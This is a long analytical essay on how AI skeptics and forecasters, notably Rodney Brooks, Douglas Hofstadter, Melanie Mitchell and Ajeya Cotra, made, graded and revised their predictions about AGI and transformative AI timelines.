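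The "next big thing" entry is the closest Brooks came to predicting LLMs. In January 2021, with GPT-3 already out, he saw no real candidate. A year later he saw two or three, but all came from deep learning, so he wrote that there was still nothing completely new. In January 2023 he thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI, the hybrid approach that Marcus favours, though he doubted it would last. In January 2024 he decided that it was LLMs and that his prediction had been right. He has since admitted that he was lucky with the year and "had no idea it would be LLMs".

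That verdict is generous, because LLMs are a form of deep learning. Brooks says in the 2026 scorecard that they use the same simple artificial neurons in many more layers. In 2022 he counted a candidate's origin in deep learning against it, but in 2024 he did not. On a strict reading, the entry is still open, with about a year left. He has also predicted that no clear winner will emerge by 2036 among the possible replacements for today's artificial neurons. If "beyond deep learning" meant a replacement for it, Brooks has moved his date from 2027 at the latest to 2036 at the earliest without saying so.

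He judged himself more strictly on the conversational agent. In January 2024 he counted that prediction as half met, because ChatGPT could now talk aloud and didn't fall into recognisable patterns, but remembered only the current conversation. In January 2026 he wrote "I was too optimistic", and said that such an agent would need a record of its experiences and that its model would probably need constant updating. By then OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations. His 2018 prediction required only "long term context", so a lenient judge could have said that the agent arrived on time.

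### A prediction about LLMs that runs to 2036

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) predicts that models able to explain which data led to an answer will be the key to using LLMs well, and that developers will surround LLMs with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He expects companies to compete over those mechanisms, most of which nobody has invented yet. The prediction covers the years up to 1 January 2036 and does not mention AGI.

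This prediction implies a larger role for LLMs than the niche he had expected in 2023, but he did not present it as a change of mind. It is also easy to fulfil, since by January 2026 he was already counting Gemini's links to web pages as progress, although such links only help readers check an answer and do not identify the training data that produced it. He also praised coding assistants, a field he considered narrow but high-impact. He thought they had improved quickly because developers had specialised and controlled them.

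Reasoning models barely affected Brooks's record of predictions. In a 2024 essay he wrote that LLMs "cannot reason at all", and that calling what they do a different kind of reasoning leads people to misjudge how well they will work. His next scorecard came out twelve days after OpenAI announced o3. It mentions disputes over "inference mechanisms (!!)" in passing, and the only new comment in its AI table is about start-ups that make home robots. Brooks called it a surprise that LLMs work as well as they do. He described them as networks that pick a likely next word, and said that adding outside mechanisms might take months, years or decades.

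Brooks's 2026 scorecard has a section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what surprised him, and neither is about AI. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. The surprise was SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

### "Hemming and hawing"

Brooks originally judged his predictions accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2025 he added a fourth verdict, "hemming and hawing", for an achievement that looks like the one he said would take much longer but isn't what people had been promised.

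In 2018 Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off would come no earlier than 2032. By the end of 2024, eight years before that date, Google's taxi company Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". But people in a control room can tell a stuck car to ignore a dead traffic light or go round a lorry, and Waymo pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks says that in 2018 everyone understood "driverless" to mean that no person would help.

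There are good reasons for this. Companies had promised taxis that would be cheap because nobody had to be paid to watch them, and a service with remote helpers doesn't prove that such taxis are possible. During a power cut in December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions across San Francisco. If forecasters had to accept every company's description of its own product, their predictions could be judged wrong on the basis of a press release.

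The category only helps Brooks, because by definition it applies when something seems to have arrived before his date, which is the only way a no-earlier-than prediction can fail. In July 2026 he did concede a point on another entry, which predicts that driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote helpers. But Waymo expected to be in only about ten cities by the end of the year, so counting them did not make his prediction wrong.

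### The July 2026 revision

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) kept all the original dates but dropped the long tables from his yearly reviews. He will now mention each prediction when its date comes up. He also settled seven entries dated 2026 to 2028 early. That leaves 19 open, none due before 2030 and five marked "not in my lifetime".

Two of the seven were about robots: one that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and one that can carry a parcel from a van into a house. Brooks dated both "no earlier than 2028", then declared himself right 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. He will very probably be right, since he has rarely seen a new technique go from the laboratory to a working robot in under ten years, but he is still assuming that neither robot will appear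 in the remaining 18 months.

The end of Brooks's prediction tables matters more, because it will make his record harder to check in its second decade than in its first. In January 2025 he said he would make new predictions for 2026 to 2036, because few of the old ones were still to come due and he wanted enough to judge. The five he published that March describe where he expects things to go, and he says they don't tell anyone when particular things will happen.

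### Too optimistic about what?

Brooks often says that his predictions, which people called pessimistic in 2018, turned out a little too optimistic. He has a good case for cars and robots. When he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, people on social media accused him of pessimism. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also hoped that laboratories would by now have delivery robots and home robots that can handle steps, but neither has appeared.

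The case is much weaker for AI that has no body. Of the 14 entries in the AI table, six are about what researchers, journalists and investors will think or write, and six are about robots. Only the conversational agent and the mouse are about software, and no entry gives a date for AI writing programs or proving theorems, the two areas where it has improved most. So the table could not have shown that he underestimated LLMs, however good they became. Although he was too optimistic about machines that have to move through the world, he did underestimate LLMs in remarks outside the table, where he ruled GPT-3 out of serious products and expected LLMs to find a niche at best.

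Being too optimistic is also a comfortable mistake for a skeptic, because it suggests that even the doubters expected too much. By January 2023, Brooks had marked 14 predictions as accurate and only one as too pessimistic, an entry about how soon investors would see through the hype. If his no-earlier-than dates had been even-odds guesses, about half of the events should have come early. His score therefore shows that he chose cautious dates, but not that he knew when the events would happen.

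### Marking one's own work

Brooks's method makes his changes easy to check. He publishes his dates, leaves the wording of his predictions unchanged and keeps his old comments online, so readers can see that he changed his test for the "next big thing" between 2022 and 2024. Few forecasters leave a record that can be used against them in this way. Marcus also grades his own predictions, but he writes a new list each year, so readers have to compare the lists to see any changes.

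Even with a fixed date, a "no earlier than" prediction stays correct however late the event happens. "No earlier than 2048" is correct for dog-like robots whether they arrive in 2048 or in 2400. To account for this, Brooks said in 2021 that he might give a separate colour to events that were still missing years after their earliest date, and he has since marked a few of these as too optimistic. He wrote that he expects to check off his two remaining dated predictions for people on Mars as "not wrong", although he now thinks they were wildly optimistic. The only physical ability with a deadline in the AI table is dexterous robot hands, by 2040, and he added "(I hope!)".

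The larger problem is that Brooks makes the predictions, interprets their wording and grades them himself. At the end of 2020 he judged that the popular press had begun to say the era of deep learning was over, as he had predicted. His main evidence was an Economist article headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in", which is a much milder claim. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by letting a panel of judges decide their bet. Brooks could do the same, or at least publish the criteria he will use before the dates arrive.

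Brooks's mouse entry, which predicts an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, will need clarifying soonest because it comes due in 2030. His comment beside it has not changed since 2018: "I will need a whole new blog post to explain this..." AI agents that keep notes and work for long stretches could soon have something like an ongoing existence. Brooks might accept them, or he might say that a file of notes is not what he meant.

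## Which other critics moved, and who said they had been wrong?

Douglas Hofstadter admitted error more fully than any other well-known critic of AI. In June 2023 he said that some of his core beliefs about minds and machines were collapsing, though he couldn't say whether machines would overtake people in five years, twenty years, or some other time. He had never had a precise estimate to revise, unlike Chollet, who announced that he had replaced one number with another. Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former doctoral student, says that recent progress astonished her but still gives no date. Andrew Ng has said for years that AGI is "decades away."

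### Hofstadter before ChatGPT

Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many readers into AI. He has long argued that a self comes from what he calls a strange loop, in which a system represents itself. His model for this was Kurt Gödel's theorem, in which a formula about numbers is also a statement about its own unprovability. Hofstadter always thought that the brain is a machine and that a computer could in principle think, but he expected this to take a very long time.

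Hofstadter said in a 2023 podcast interview with Kim (*Doug Hofstadter*) that he had thought it would be hundreds of years before a machine came close to the human mind, and had never imagined one surpassing it. When he learned to program, around 1960, one typing error could ruin a program, and AI seemed to him the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He was recalling this about sixty years later, so his estimate is weaker evidence than a prediction published at the time.

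In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess, an early sign that Hofstadter might be wrong. According to Mitchell's 2019 book, he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong".

He also worried about machines long before ChatGPT, and organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. In a 2017 *Q&A* with Quartz, he denied that existing AI was intelligent, but said he had begun to doubt his old picture of its future. He had imagined machine intelligence rising toward the human level and levelling off just below it. After the victories of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, he wondered whether it would pass the human level and keep rising.

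Hofstadter sounded more confident in January 2018, in an Atlantic article about Google Translate. The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) reproduces one of his tests, a remark about a couple who own two of everything. In French, the words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, so Google Translate turned "his car and her car" into "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show that the cars have different owners. He concluded that machines with ideas and experiences like ours were "still extremely far away", then added that this was at least what he "fervently hopes".

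That admission is a reason to discount Hofstadter's early forecasts. He admired the human mind and did not want anything to outdo it, which may be partly why he predicted distant dates.

GPT-3 did not change Hofstadter's mind. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson recalls an email exchange of about June 2022 in which Hofstadter, Marcus and others were more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities. That month, Hofstadter described absurd questions that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 in an essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. Its answers included the claim that fried eggs usually eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and a date for Egypt's second crossing of the Golden Gate Bridge. He called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

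In that essay he gave a rough date only for a machine that knew itself as well as a person does. He wrote that it was "at least decades away", but asked readers not to hold him to it because the world was changing faster than he had expected. He also accepted that networks with sight, hearing and a body might learn to recognise nonsense before then.

### "Some part of me says five years"

A year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, he told Kim that machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people. He said that when people asked what he meant by "soon", part of him answered five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. He compared the change to a tsunami and said he thought about it practically every day.

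Hofstadter named the achievements that had worn down his beliefs, in roughly the order they happened: chess, Go, translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and poetry. In 2018 he had found machine translation shallow. Two weeks after the interview appeared, he added another achievement, seeing the essence of a situation, which people do by analogy. He has argued since well before AI could do this that intelligence largely consists of it. He said AI now did it all the time, though two years earlier it could not do so reliably.

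Hofstadter was also surprised that deep thinking could come out of an LLM, a network in which signals travel only from the first layer to the last. He told Kim that his never having expected this "just shows that I'm naive". His theory had led readers to expect that a thinking machine would need loops. Aaronson, who took the same lesson from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when young, points out in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) that LLMs can discuss themselves without anyone having had to build self-reference into them.

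Some readers of the interview thought Hofstadter had conceded too much. An LLM adds each new word to the text and processes the whole text again before generating the next one, so its output loops back into its input. Aaronson doesn't count this as self-reference. If it does count, LLMs are less of a problem for Hofstadter's theory than he thought. They are still a problem for his forecast, because engineers got this loop with almost no extra effort, and he had expected the necessary loop to take decades or more.

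The clearest change in his forecasts is that in 2023 he thought a machine more intelligent than people was possible within five years, having previously described everything of the kind as decades or centuries away. His 2022 statement implies 2042 or later, while his 2023 answers give 2028, 2043 or no year at all, so the dates overlap slightly at the far end. But in 2022 he was predicting when a machine would know itself, and in 2023 when one would be more intelligent than people, which could happen without self-knowledge.

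The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, which brought the interview to many people's attention, notes that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. He had therefore long feared this outcome, and ChatGPT led him to expect it. The change seemed sudden to listeners who knew only his public criticism of GPT-3.

### What Hofstadter did not concede

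Hofstadter still did not trust LLMs. In a statement published in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities on it.

He has also partly retreated from his position on consciousness. He had argued to Kim that words have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. The new chatbots' words seemed to do that, and he felt he had to grant that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew where on it we were.

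In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* (2025), Marcus published a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed an LLM had become conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, all full of excited talk about recursion. He found no genuine thinking in any of the LLM-written passages they contained, and said that being an "I" means having experiences in the physical world.

In the letter, he does not discuss when machines will outperform people. The letter could be read as partly retracting his view of consciousness in the 2023 interview, where he told Kim that GPT-4 seemed to have something that merited the word "I". But he was judging a particular kind of text, written by models that had absorbed thousands of stories about conscious robots. He could think those passages empty and still expect machines to overtake people by 2028.

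### Mitchell's opposite lesson from chess

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has been more consistent than Hofstadter and has never given a year. In November 2018 she published a New York Times article on AI hype. According to the blog post *Melanie Miller says, As someone who has worked in A.I. for decades* (2018), which gets her surname wrong, she had seen similar predictions of imminent human-level AI fail and was certain the latest would too. Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, also treated human-level AI as very far off.

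Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* asks why researchers keep expecting success too soon, and blames four fallacies:

- Narrow skill is a first step toward general intelligence.
- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- A program that engineers describe with words like "learn" and "understand" does what people mean by those words.
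- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can do without a body.

The paper supports a later date than the optimists gave, but not a specific one. If the optimists of 2021 expected AGI in ten years and were making all four mistakes, AGI could have been twenty or two hundred years away.

In January 2025 Mitchell said on Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) that she thought "we need a couple breakthroughs", one of them in making systems more trustworthy and more aware of whether their statements are true. That sounds closer than very far off, but she didn't say how long the breakthroughs would take. Although she had been certain in 2018, by March 2026 she was describing disagreement over timelines as a sign of how uncertain things are, in Riley's interview *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026).

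That summer, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she admitted her surprise at how far AI had come by training on huge amounts of human language and images: "I never would've dreamed it." The host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, reminded her that about five years earlier she had told him machines couldn't transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they had trained on. She had been thinking of a program that played an Atari game superbly until someone moved the paddle a few pixels. Asked if this was still true, she said that LLMs have trained on everything, so in some sense they don't need to transfer anything, and that she didn't know how to apply the idea of transfer to them.

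That answer is fair, but it leaves no clear way to test her old criticism. A model that writes software, explains poetry and proves theorems does what she said machines couldn't do, unless its enormous training means those abilities don't count. If they don't, nobody can tell whether a model has learned to transfer without knowing what was in its training data, which companies seldom publish.

Mitchell and Hofstadter disagree most clearly about what to learn from a machine's success. Both had heard experts say that superhuman chess would need general intelligence, and both saw Deep Blue play it without any. Hofstadter came to fear that machines would master other abilities the same way. Mitchell concluded that chess needed less intelligence than people had supposed, and she says the same of speech recognition and conversation. Her conclusion is sound for each case, but if every success only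 shows that the task was easier than it looked, no series of successes could count as progress toward AGI.

Mitchell avoids that trap by asking for better experiments. Her favourite example is Clever Hans, a German horse in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading people's faces. Mitchell also mentions an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams and could still answer them without the diagrams, apparently by using clues in the wording. An AI that kept succeeding under such controls would give her a reason to change her mind.

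She was less careful about other people's forecasts in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She lists Herbert Simon's failed 1965 prediction and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, then says that "the predictions persist" and cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. The end of that range was still seven months away, so it was too early to group his prediction with Simon's.

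### Etzioni and Ng

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI until 2022. In 2016 he asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are senior researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. The poll defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is a higher bar than AGI. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 said it would take more than 25, and 20 said never. Etzioni concluded that the last two groups, 92.5% of respondents, put it beyond the foreseeable horizon.

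The poll shows only that the 54 respondents in the biggest group expected a date of 2041 or later, so it doesn't separate those who expected 2045 from those who expected 2300. Etzioni's reading also assumes that no one can foresee more than 25 years ahead, but plenty of surveys of researchers in 2016 covered longer periods.

In her 2019 book, Mitchell quoted Oren Etzioni's advice on predicting human-level AI: "Take your estimate, double it, triple it, quadruple it." He presumably meant that everyone's estimates are much too short. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (October 2020), he discussed what would count as real signs of approaching AGI. These remarks all came before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether it changed his mind.

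Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research team and the online teaching company Coursera, is well known for comparing fears of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Before ChatGPT, he said AGI was decades away, and he has kept saying so. If "decades" means at least twenty years, he was ruling out AGI before 2039 when he said it in 2019, and before 2044 when he said it in 2024. Because he keeps giving the same time span, the earliest date it implies moves one year later each year.

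Ng's continued use of "decades" implies that nothing released in those years raised his estimate of the yearly chance of AGI. As with the constant 7% rate, this need not be evasive. "Decades" is also vague enough that someone could keep using it after moving from eighty years to twenty.

| Critic | Earlier statement | Later statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | 2018: extremely far away | 2023: perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20, perhaps unknowable | The horizon and the date, both much nearer; he said so |
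| Mitchell | 2018: certain that forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fail | 2026: astonished by progress; timelines uncertain | Her confidence; she has given no date to compare |
| Etzioni | 2016: superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon | 2019: multiply any estimate several times | Only the wording |
| Ng | Before ChatGPT: decades away | After ChatGPT: decades away | The implied date, later by the years that passed |

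### Against LLMs, but with early dates

A researcher can dismiss LLMs without thinking AGI is far off, as Richard Sutton and Jeff Hawkins do.

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Many believers in scaling cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computing always beat methods built on human knowledge. But in 2025 Sutton told Patel that LLMs were the wrong approach. He argued that they learn to imitate what people write, while an intelligent agent should pursue goals and learn from the consequences of its actions.

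He has nevertheless given a 25% chance that researchers will understand intelligence by 2030. Assuming a constant rate from 2025, that is about 5.6% a year, with a median date of around 2037. Many LLM enthusiasts would have given a later date before ChatGPT. AGI could take some years longer, because understanding intelligence is not quite the same as building it.

Hawkins invented the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, then founded Numenta, a company that studies how the brain's cortex works. In his theory, the cortex consists of many thousands of small, similar columns, each of which learns its own model of an object as the body moves around it. The columns then vote on what the object is. LLMs have nothing like this, so Hawkins doesn't expect them to become intelligent in the way people are. Yet he has said that building a machine that thinks like a person will not take decades and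 could take "a few years, optimistically".

Both men are predicting when their own research will succeed, as LeCun does when he talks about world models. This makes their estimates less reassuring than they look, because each thinks a different ingredient is missing. They can't all be right about the key ingredient unless AGI needs a mixture. Each also has an ordinary reason to choose a near date, since it helps attract funding.

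The same disagreement weakens a common argument against early AGI. Sutton, Hawkins, LeCun and Chollet have all said that AGI, or something close to it, could come fairly soon by a route other than LLMs. Skeptics often cite them, accurately, as eminent researchers who doubt LLMs, but anyone who relies on their authority for that should at least explain why the four are wrong about how soon AGI could come.

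### Refusing to name a date

Other critics won't predict a date. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, considers "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. She thinks AGI is too poorly defined to forecast, because the people who talk about it don't know what would count as reaching it or as progress toward it. She also thinks that giving even a distant date accepts the companies' assumption that AI development leads to AGI.

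Bender's best-known argument, made in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, is that a system trained only on the form of language gets no closer to understanding by predicting text better. Bender and Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. When the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

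Bender made a similar point in Undark magazine's September 2026 interviews with five experts on whether AI can match human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, reports her view that people attach meaning to words and machines don't. He objects that none of the experts explains how people do this, and suspects that the experts don't know. Hofstadter does offer an account, in which words have meaning when they reliably track the world, but by that account chatbots' words already have some meaning.

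Other researchers object to the vocabulary without relying on a theory of meaning. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, was already warning against the term "artificial intelligence" in 2019. In an October interview with Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and complained that companies had replaced "AI" with "AGI" and then "superintelligence" as each term lost its impact. Mitchell, like LeCun, doubts that human intelligence is general.

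Bender's refusal to predict a date for AGI can't turn out wrong, because she has not accepted any description of what such a machine would have to do. Booch, by contrast, says that AGI will not come in your lifetime, which a single machine could disprove. Bender can't be proved right either, and governments or students deciding what to prepare for learn nothing from her about what to expect in 2030 or 2050.

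This reply is only partly fair. Declining to answer a question is correct if the question really is confused, and Marcus and Brundage needed ten separate tasks and a panel of judges before they could bet on anything like AGI. But the refusal shouldn't extend to questions about specific tasks like those. People can ask when AI will do most paid office work, or run a laboratory, without using the word "intelligence".

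The octopus argument has testable consequences. Bender and Koller included GPT-2's useless replies to the request about the bear. Current LLMs give sensible advice in such cases, including ones that probably nobody has written about before. Bender can say that good advice is still not understanding, and she may be right. But then her theory of meaning no longer limits what LLMs can do, which is mostly what people concerned about jobs or dangers need to know.

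Mitchell distrusts the term AGI but still made a testable prediction about it. In January 2025 she told Science Friday that AGI had so much cachet that people would try to redefine it into existence, and that somebody would call the current systems AGI by the end of the year. OpenAI announced an "AGI era" in September 2026.

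## How did researchers with numerical long-range forecasts revise them?

Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and her later statements suggest even earlier dates. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who research AI progress, bet against short timelines in 2022 and had both conceded by the end of 2023. Their colleague Ege Erdil moved his forecast from 2045 or later to 2040. Most of these forecasters expected deep learning to keep improving but thought it had a long way to go. They also gave probabilities for specific years, so changes in their views can be measured.

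### How Cotra's 2020 report reached its date

Cotra wrote the report because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much of its money to put into AI risk. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI could meet this definition without matching people at everything.

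Earlier forecasters such as Kurzweil estimated that a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out the large cost of training. A powerful enough computer still needs the right program, and finding that program by training takes far more computation than running it. She therefore estimated when somebody could afford the training.

Cotra started with the brain, which has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second. If each firing does the work of one to ten floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a computer), the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. Engineers usually do worse than evolution at first, as with cameras and eyes, but a transformative model would not need all of a brain's abilities. Weighing these two considerations, she guessed that the model would need ten times the brain's computation,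 or 10^16 FLOP a second.

The next step was the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the model's computation per second, and *P* is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. *KP*^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs, with *K* and α estimated from existing networks. *H*, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. With about 3 × 10^14 parameters and 10^13 examples, the total is around 10^29 × *H*. (Cotra's full calculation, which used ranges throughout, centred on about 10^30 × *H*.)

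Cotra was most uncertain about *H*, the time it takes to get feedback on a model's output. Feedback is almost immediate when a model predicts the next word, but might take months when it plans a research project. She considered values from one second to several years plausible, and training compute rises in proportion to *H*. She split this range into three and added three other comparisons with biology. Each weight in the table is her probability that the comparison gives the workable route requiring the least compute.

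| Anchor | Computation needed to train the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what one brain uses while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
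| Evolution | What all animal brains have used since evolution produced them | 10% |
| None of these | – | 10% |

Finally, she projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and much more later, that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The probability for any year is the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount. According to Astral Codex Ten, the results were 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

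These dates are for when the training becomes affordable. The AI itself could arrive later if data is scarce, or earlier if researchers find a cheaper method. Cotra thought such factors roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to 2050. She considered 2040 the earliest median one could plausibly defend and 2080 the latest. She also told Filan that people should have been very uncertain about the date before her report and should remain so after it.

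### From 2050 to 2040

In August 2022, about four months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra published a new median forecast of about 2040, at the edge of what she had called plausible two years earlier. The table shows how much the rest of her forecast changed.

| Chance of transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | About 8% | 15% | 2 times |
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3 times |
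| By 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 times |

The 8% is an estimate from the 2020 model, which gave about 5% by 2028 and 9% by 2031. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so the first row works out as follows:

2020: 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.087

2022: 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176

0.176 / 0.087 = about 2

The change looks large or modest depending on the measure. Her median date for transformative AI moved ten years earlier. Her expected wait fell by 12 years, from 30 to 18, because two years had also passed between the forecasts. Yet in 2022 she still thought there was an 85% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2030.

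One reader noticed that the yearly chance implied by the new forecast fell sharply, from nearly 4% in the late 2030s to only 1% in the 2040s. Cotra said she might smooth the curve if she thought about it longer, but defended its general shape. She argued that spending on training was rising quickly from a low base and could not do so forever. If developers were already spending tens of billions of dollars on a model in the 2040s without success, each further year would add less to the chance of success.

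Cotra moved her date ten years earlier partly because she changed the definition of what she was forecasting. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a model able to do most AI research would be enough, because it could then quickly help build the more general one. If the field needed ten years to produce an AI scientist, and AI researchers made it work ten times faster, the wait would be one year. She called this her most important reason for the earlier date.

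The lower bar also made training look cheaper. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need practice at learning difficult new skills, where feedback comes slowly. An AI that only speeds up AI research might not need this practice, since programs give quick feedback and plenty of code exists to learn from. She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Some evidence supported later dates, however. New research showed that large models need more data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower to turn language models into products than she expected.

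### Why it matters that she only thought about it more

Cotra wrote that most of the 2022 changes came from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", and that events played a smaller part. The changes are therefore weak evidence about AI progress between 2020 and 2022. When a forecaster moves a date because a model did something unexpected, other people can learn from the same event, but a change based on a consideration she could have noticed earlier mainly shows that her first estimate was off.

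She may also have been following her colleagues. One critic pointed out that her dates moved in the same direction as opinion around her, with little new evidence to explain the change. He suspected that social pressure had determined which answer was respectable in 2020, and that if one input had come out differently, other inputs would have shifted to keep the answer respectable.

The suspicion is hard to test. In Cotra's defence, the input that later proved most wrong came from almost the only relevant study at the time, so she had little room to choose a convenient number. But her 2022 post lists several other changes that shortened the forecast, so the model did leave room for judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing each input he disagreed with in her spreadsheet when it came out, and getting a median of around 2030.

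Cotra described pressures to revise her forecast both too little and too much. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to change her forecast too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and short timelines made her career choices look better. For two years, people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said they were too early.

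### The input that was most wrong

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, and Cotra admitted in 2020 that she had spent less time estimating this reduction than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the best system of 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimize for it as directly as for a fixed image test.

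According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but they actually improved by about 200% a year, halving the computation needed roughly every seven and a half months. Later research found that the measured rate depends heavily on the task, and that matching a 2012 system at recognising images was an easy task with few gains left. Without Cotra's downward adjustment, the image study would have implied about 70% a year, which was also much too slow.

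Developers also bought computing power somewhat faster than she expected. Combining it with better algorithms, Cotra's model had effective computation growing 3.6 times a year, while the true figure was about 10.7 times. Astral Codex Ten puts the whole distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. At constant rates, that would take:

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = about 22 years

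12 / log₁₀ 10.7 = about 12 years

Starting in 2020, the first rate gives 2042 and the second gives 2032. This calculation is rough, partly because Cotra expected growth to slow later, but it shows how an error in a growth rate compounds over the years. By contrast, a tenfold error in the computation a dollar buys moves the date by only about two years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which let AI speed up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten found that the strange-looking anchors mattered much less. The extreme ones cancelled each other out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the result.

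The corrected model may also be wrong, since AGI has not arrived and nobody yet knows how much computation it requires. But the correction explains why a forecaster could correctly predict that more computation would keep improving AI and still give a date that now looks about twenty years too late.

### Cotra's later forecasts

In a comment some time after the 2022 post, Cotra gave a milestone well short of transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2028 and a median date of about 2031 or 2032. Because the milestone is different, the change from 2040 is smaller than it looks.

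She has since made yearly predictions, which are easier to check. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed her December 2024 predictions for 2025. She had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on it rose from about 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, a week after she made her prediction. She had been much too pessimistic about the combined annual revenue of three AI companies, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion, though part of the gap may come from a low starting figure.

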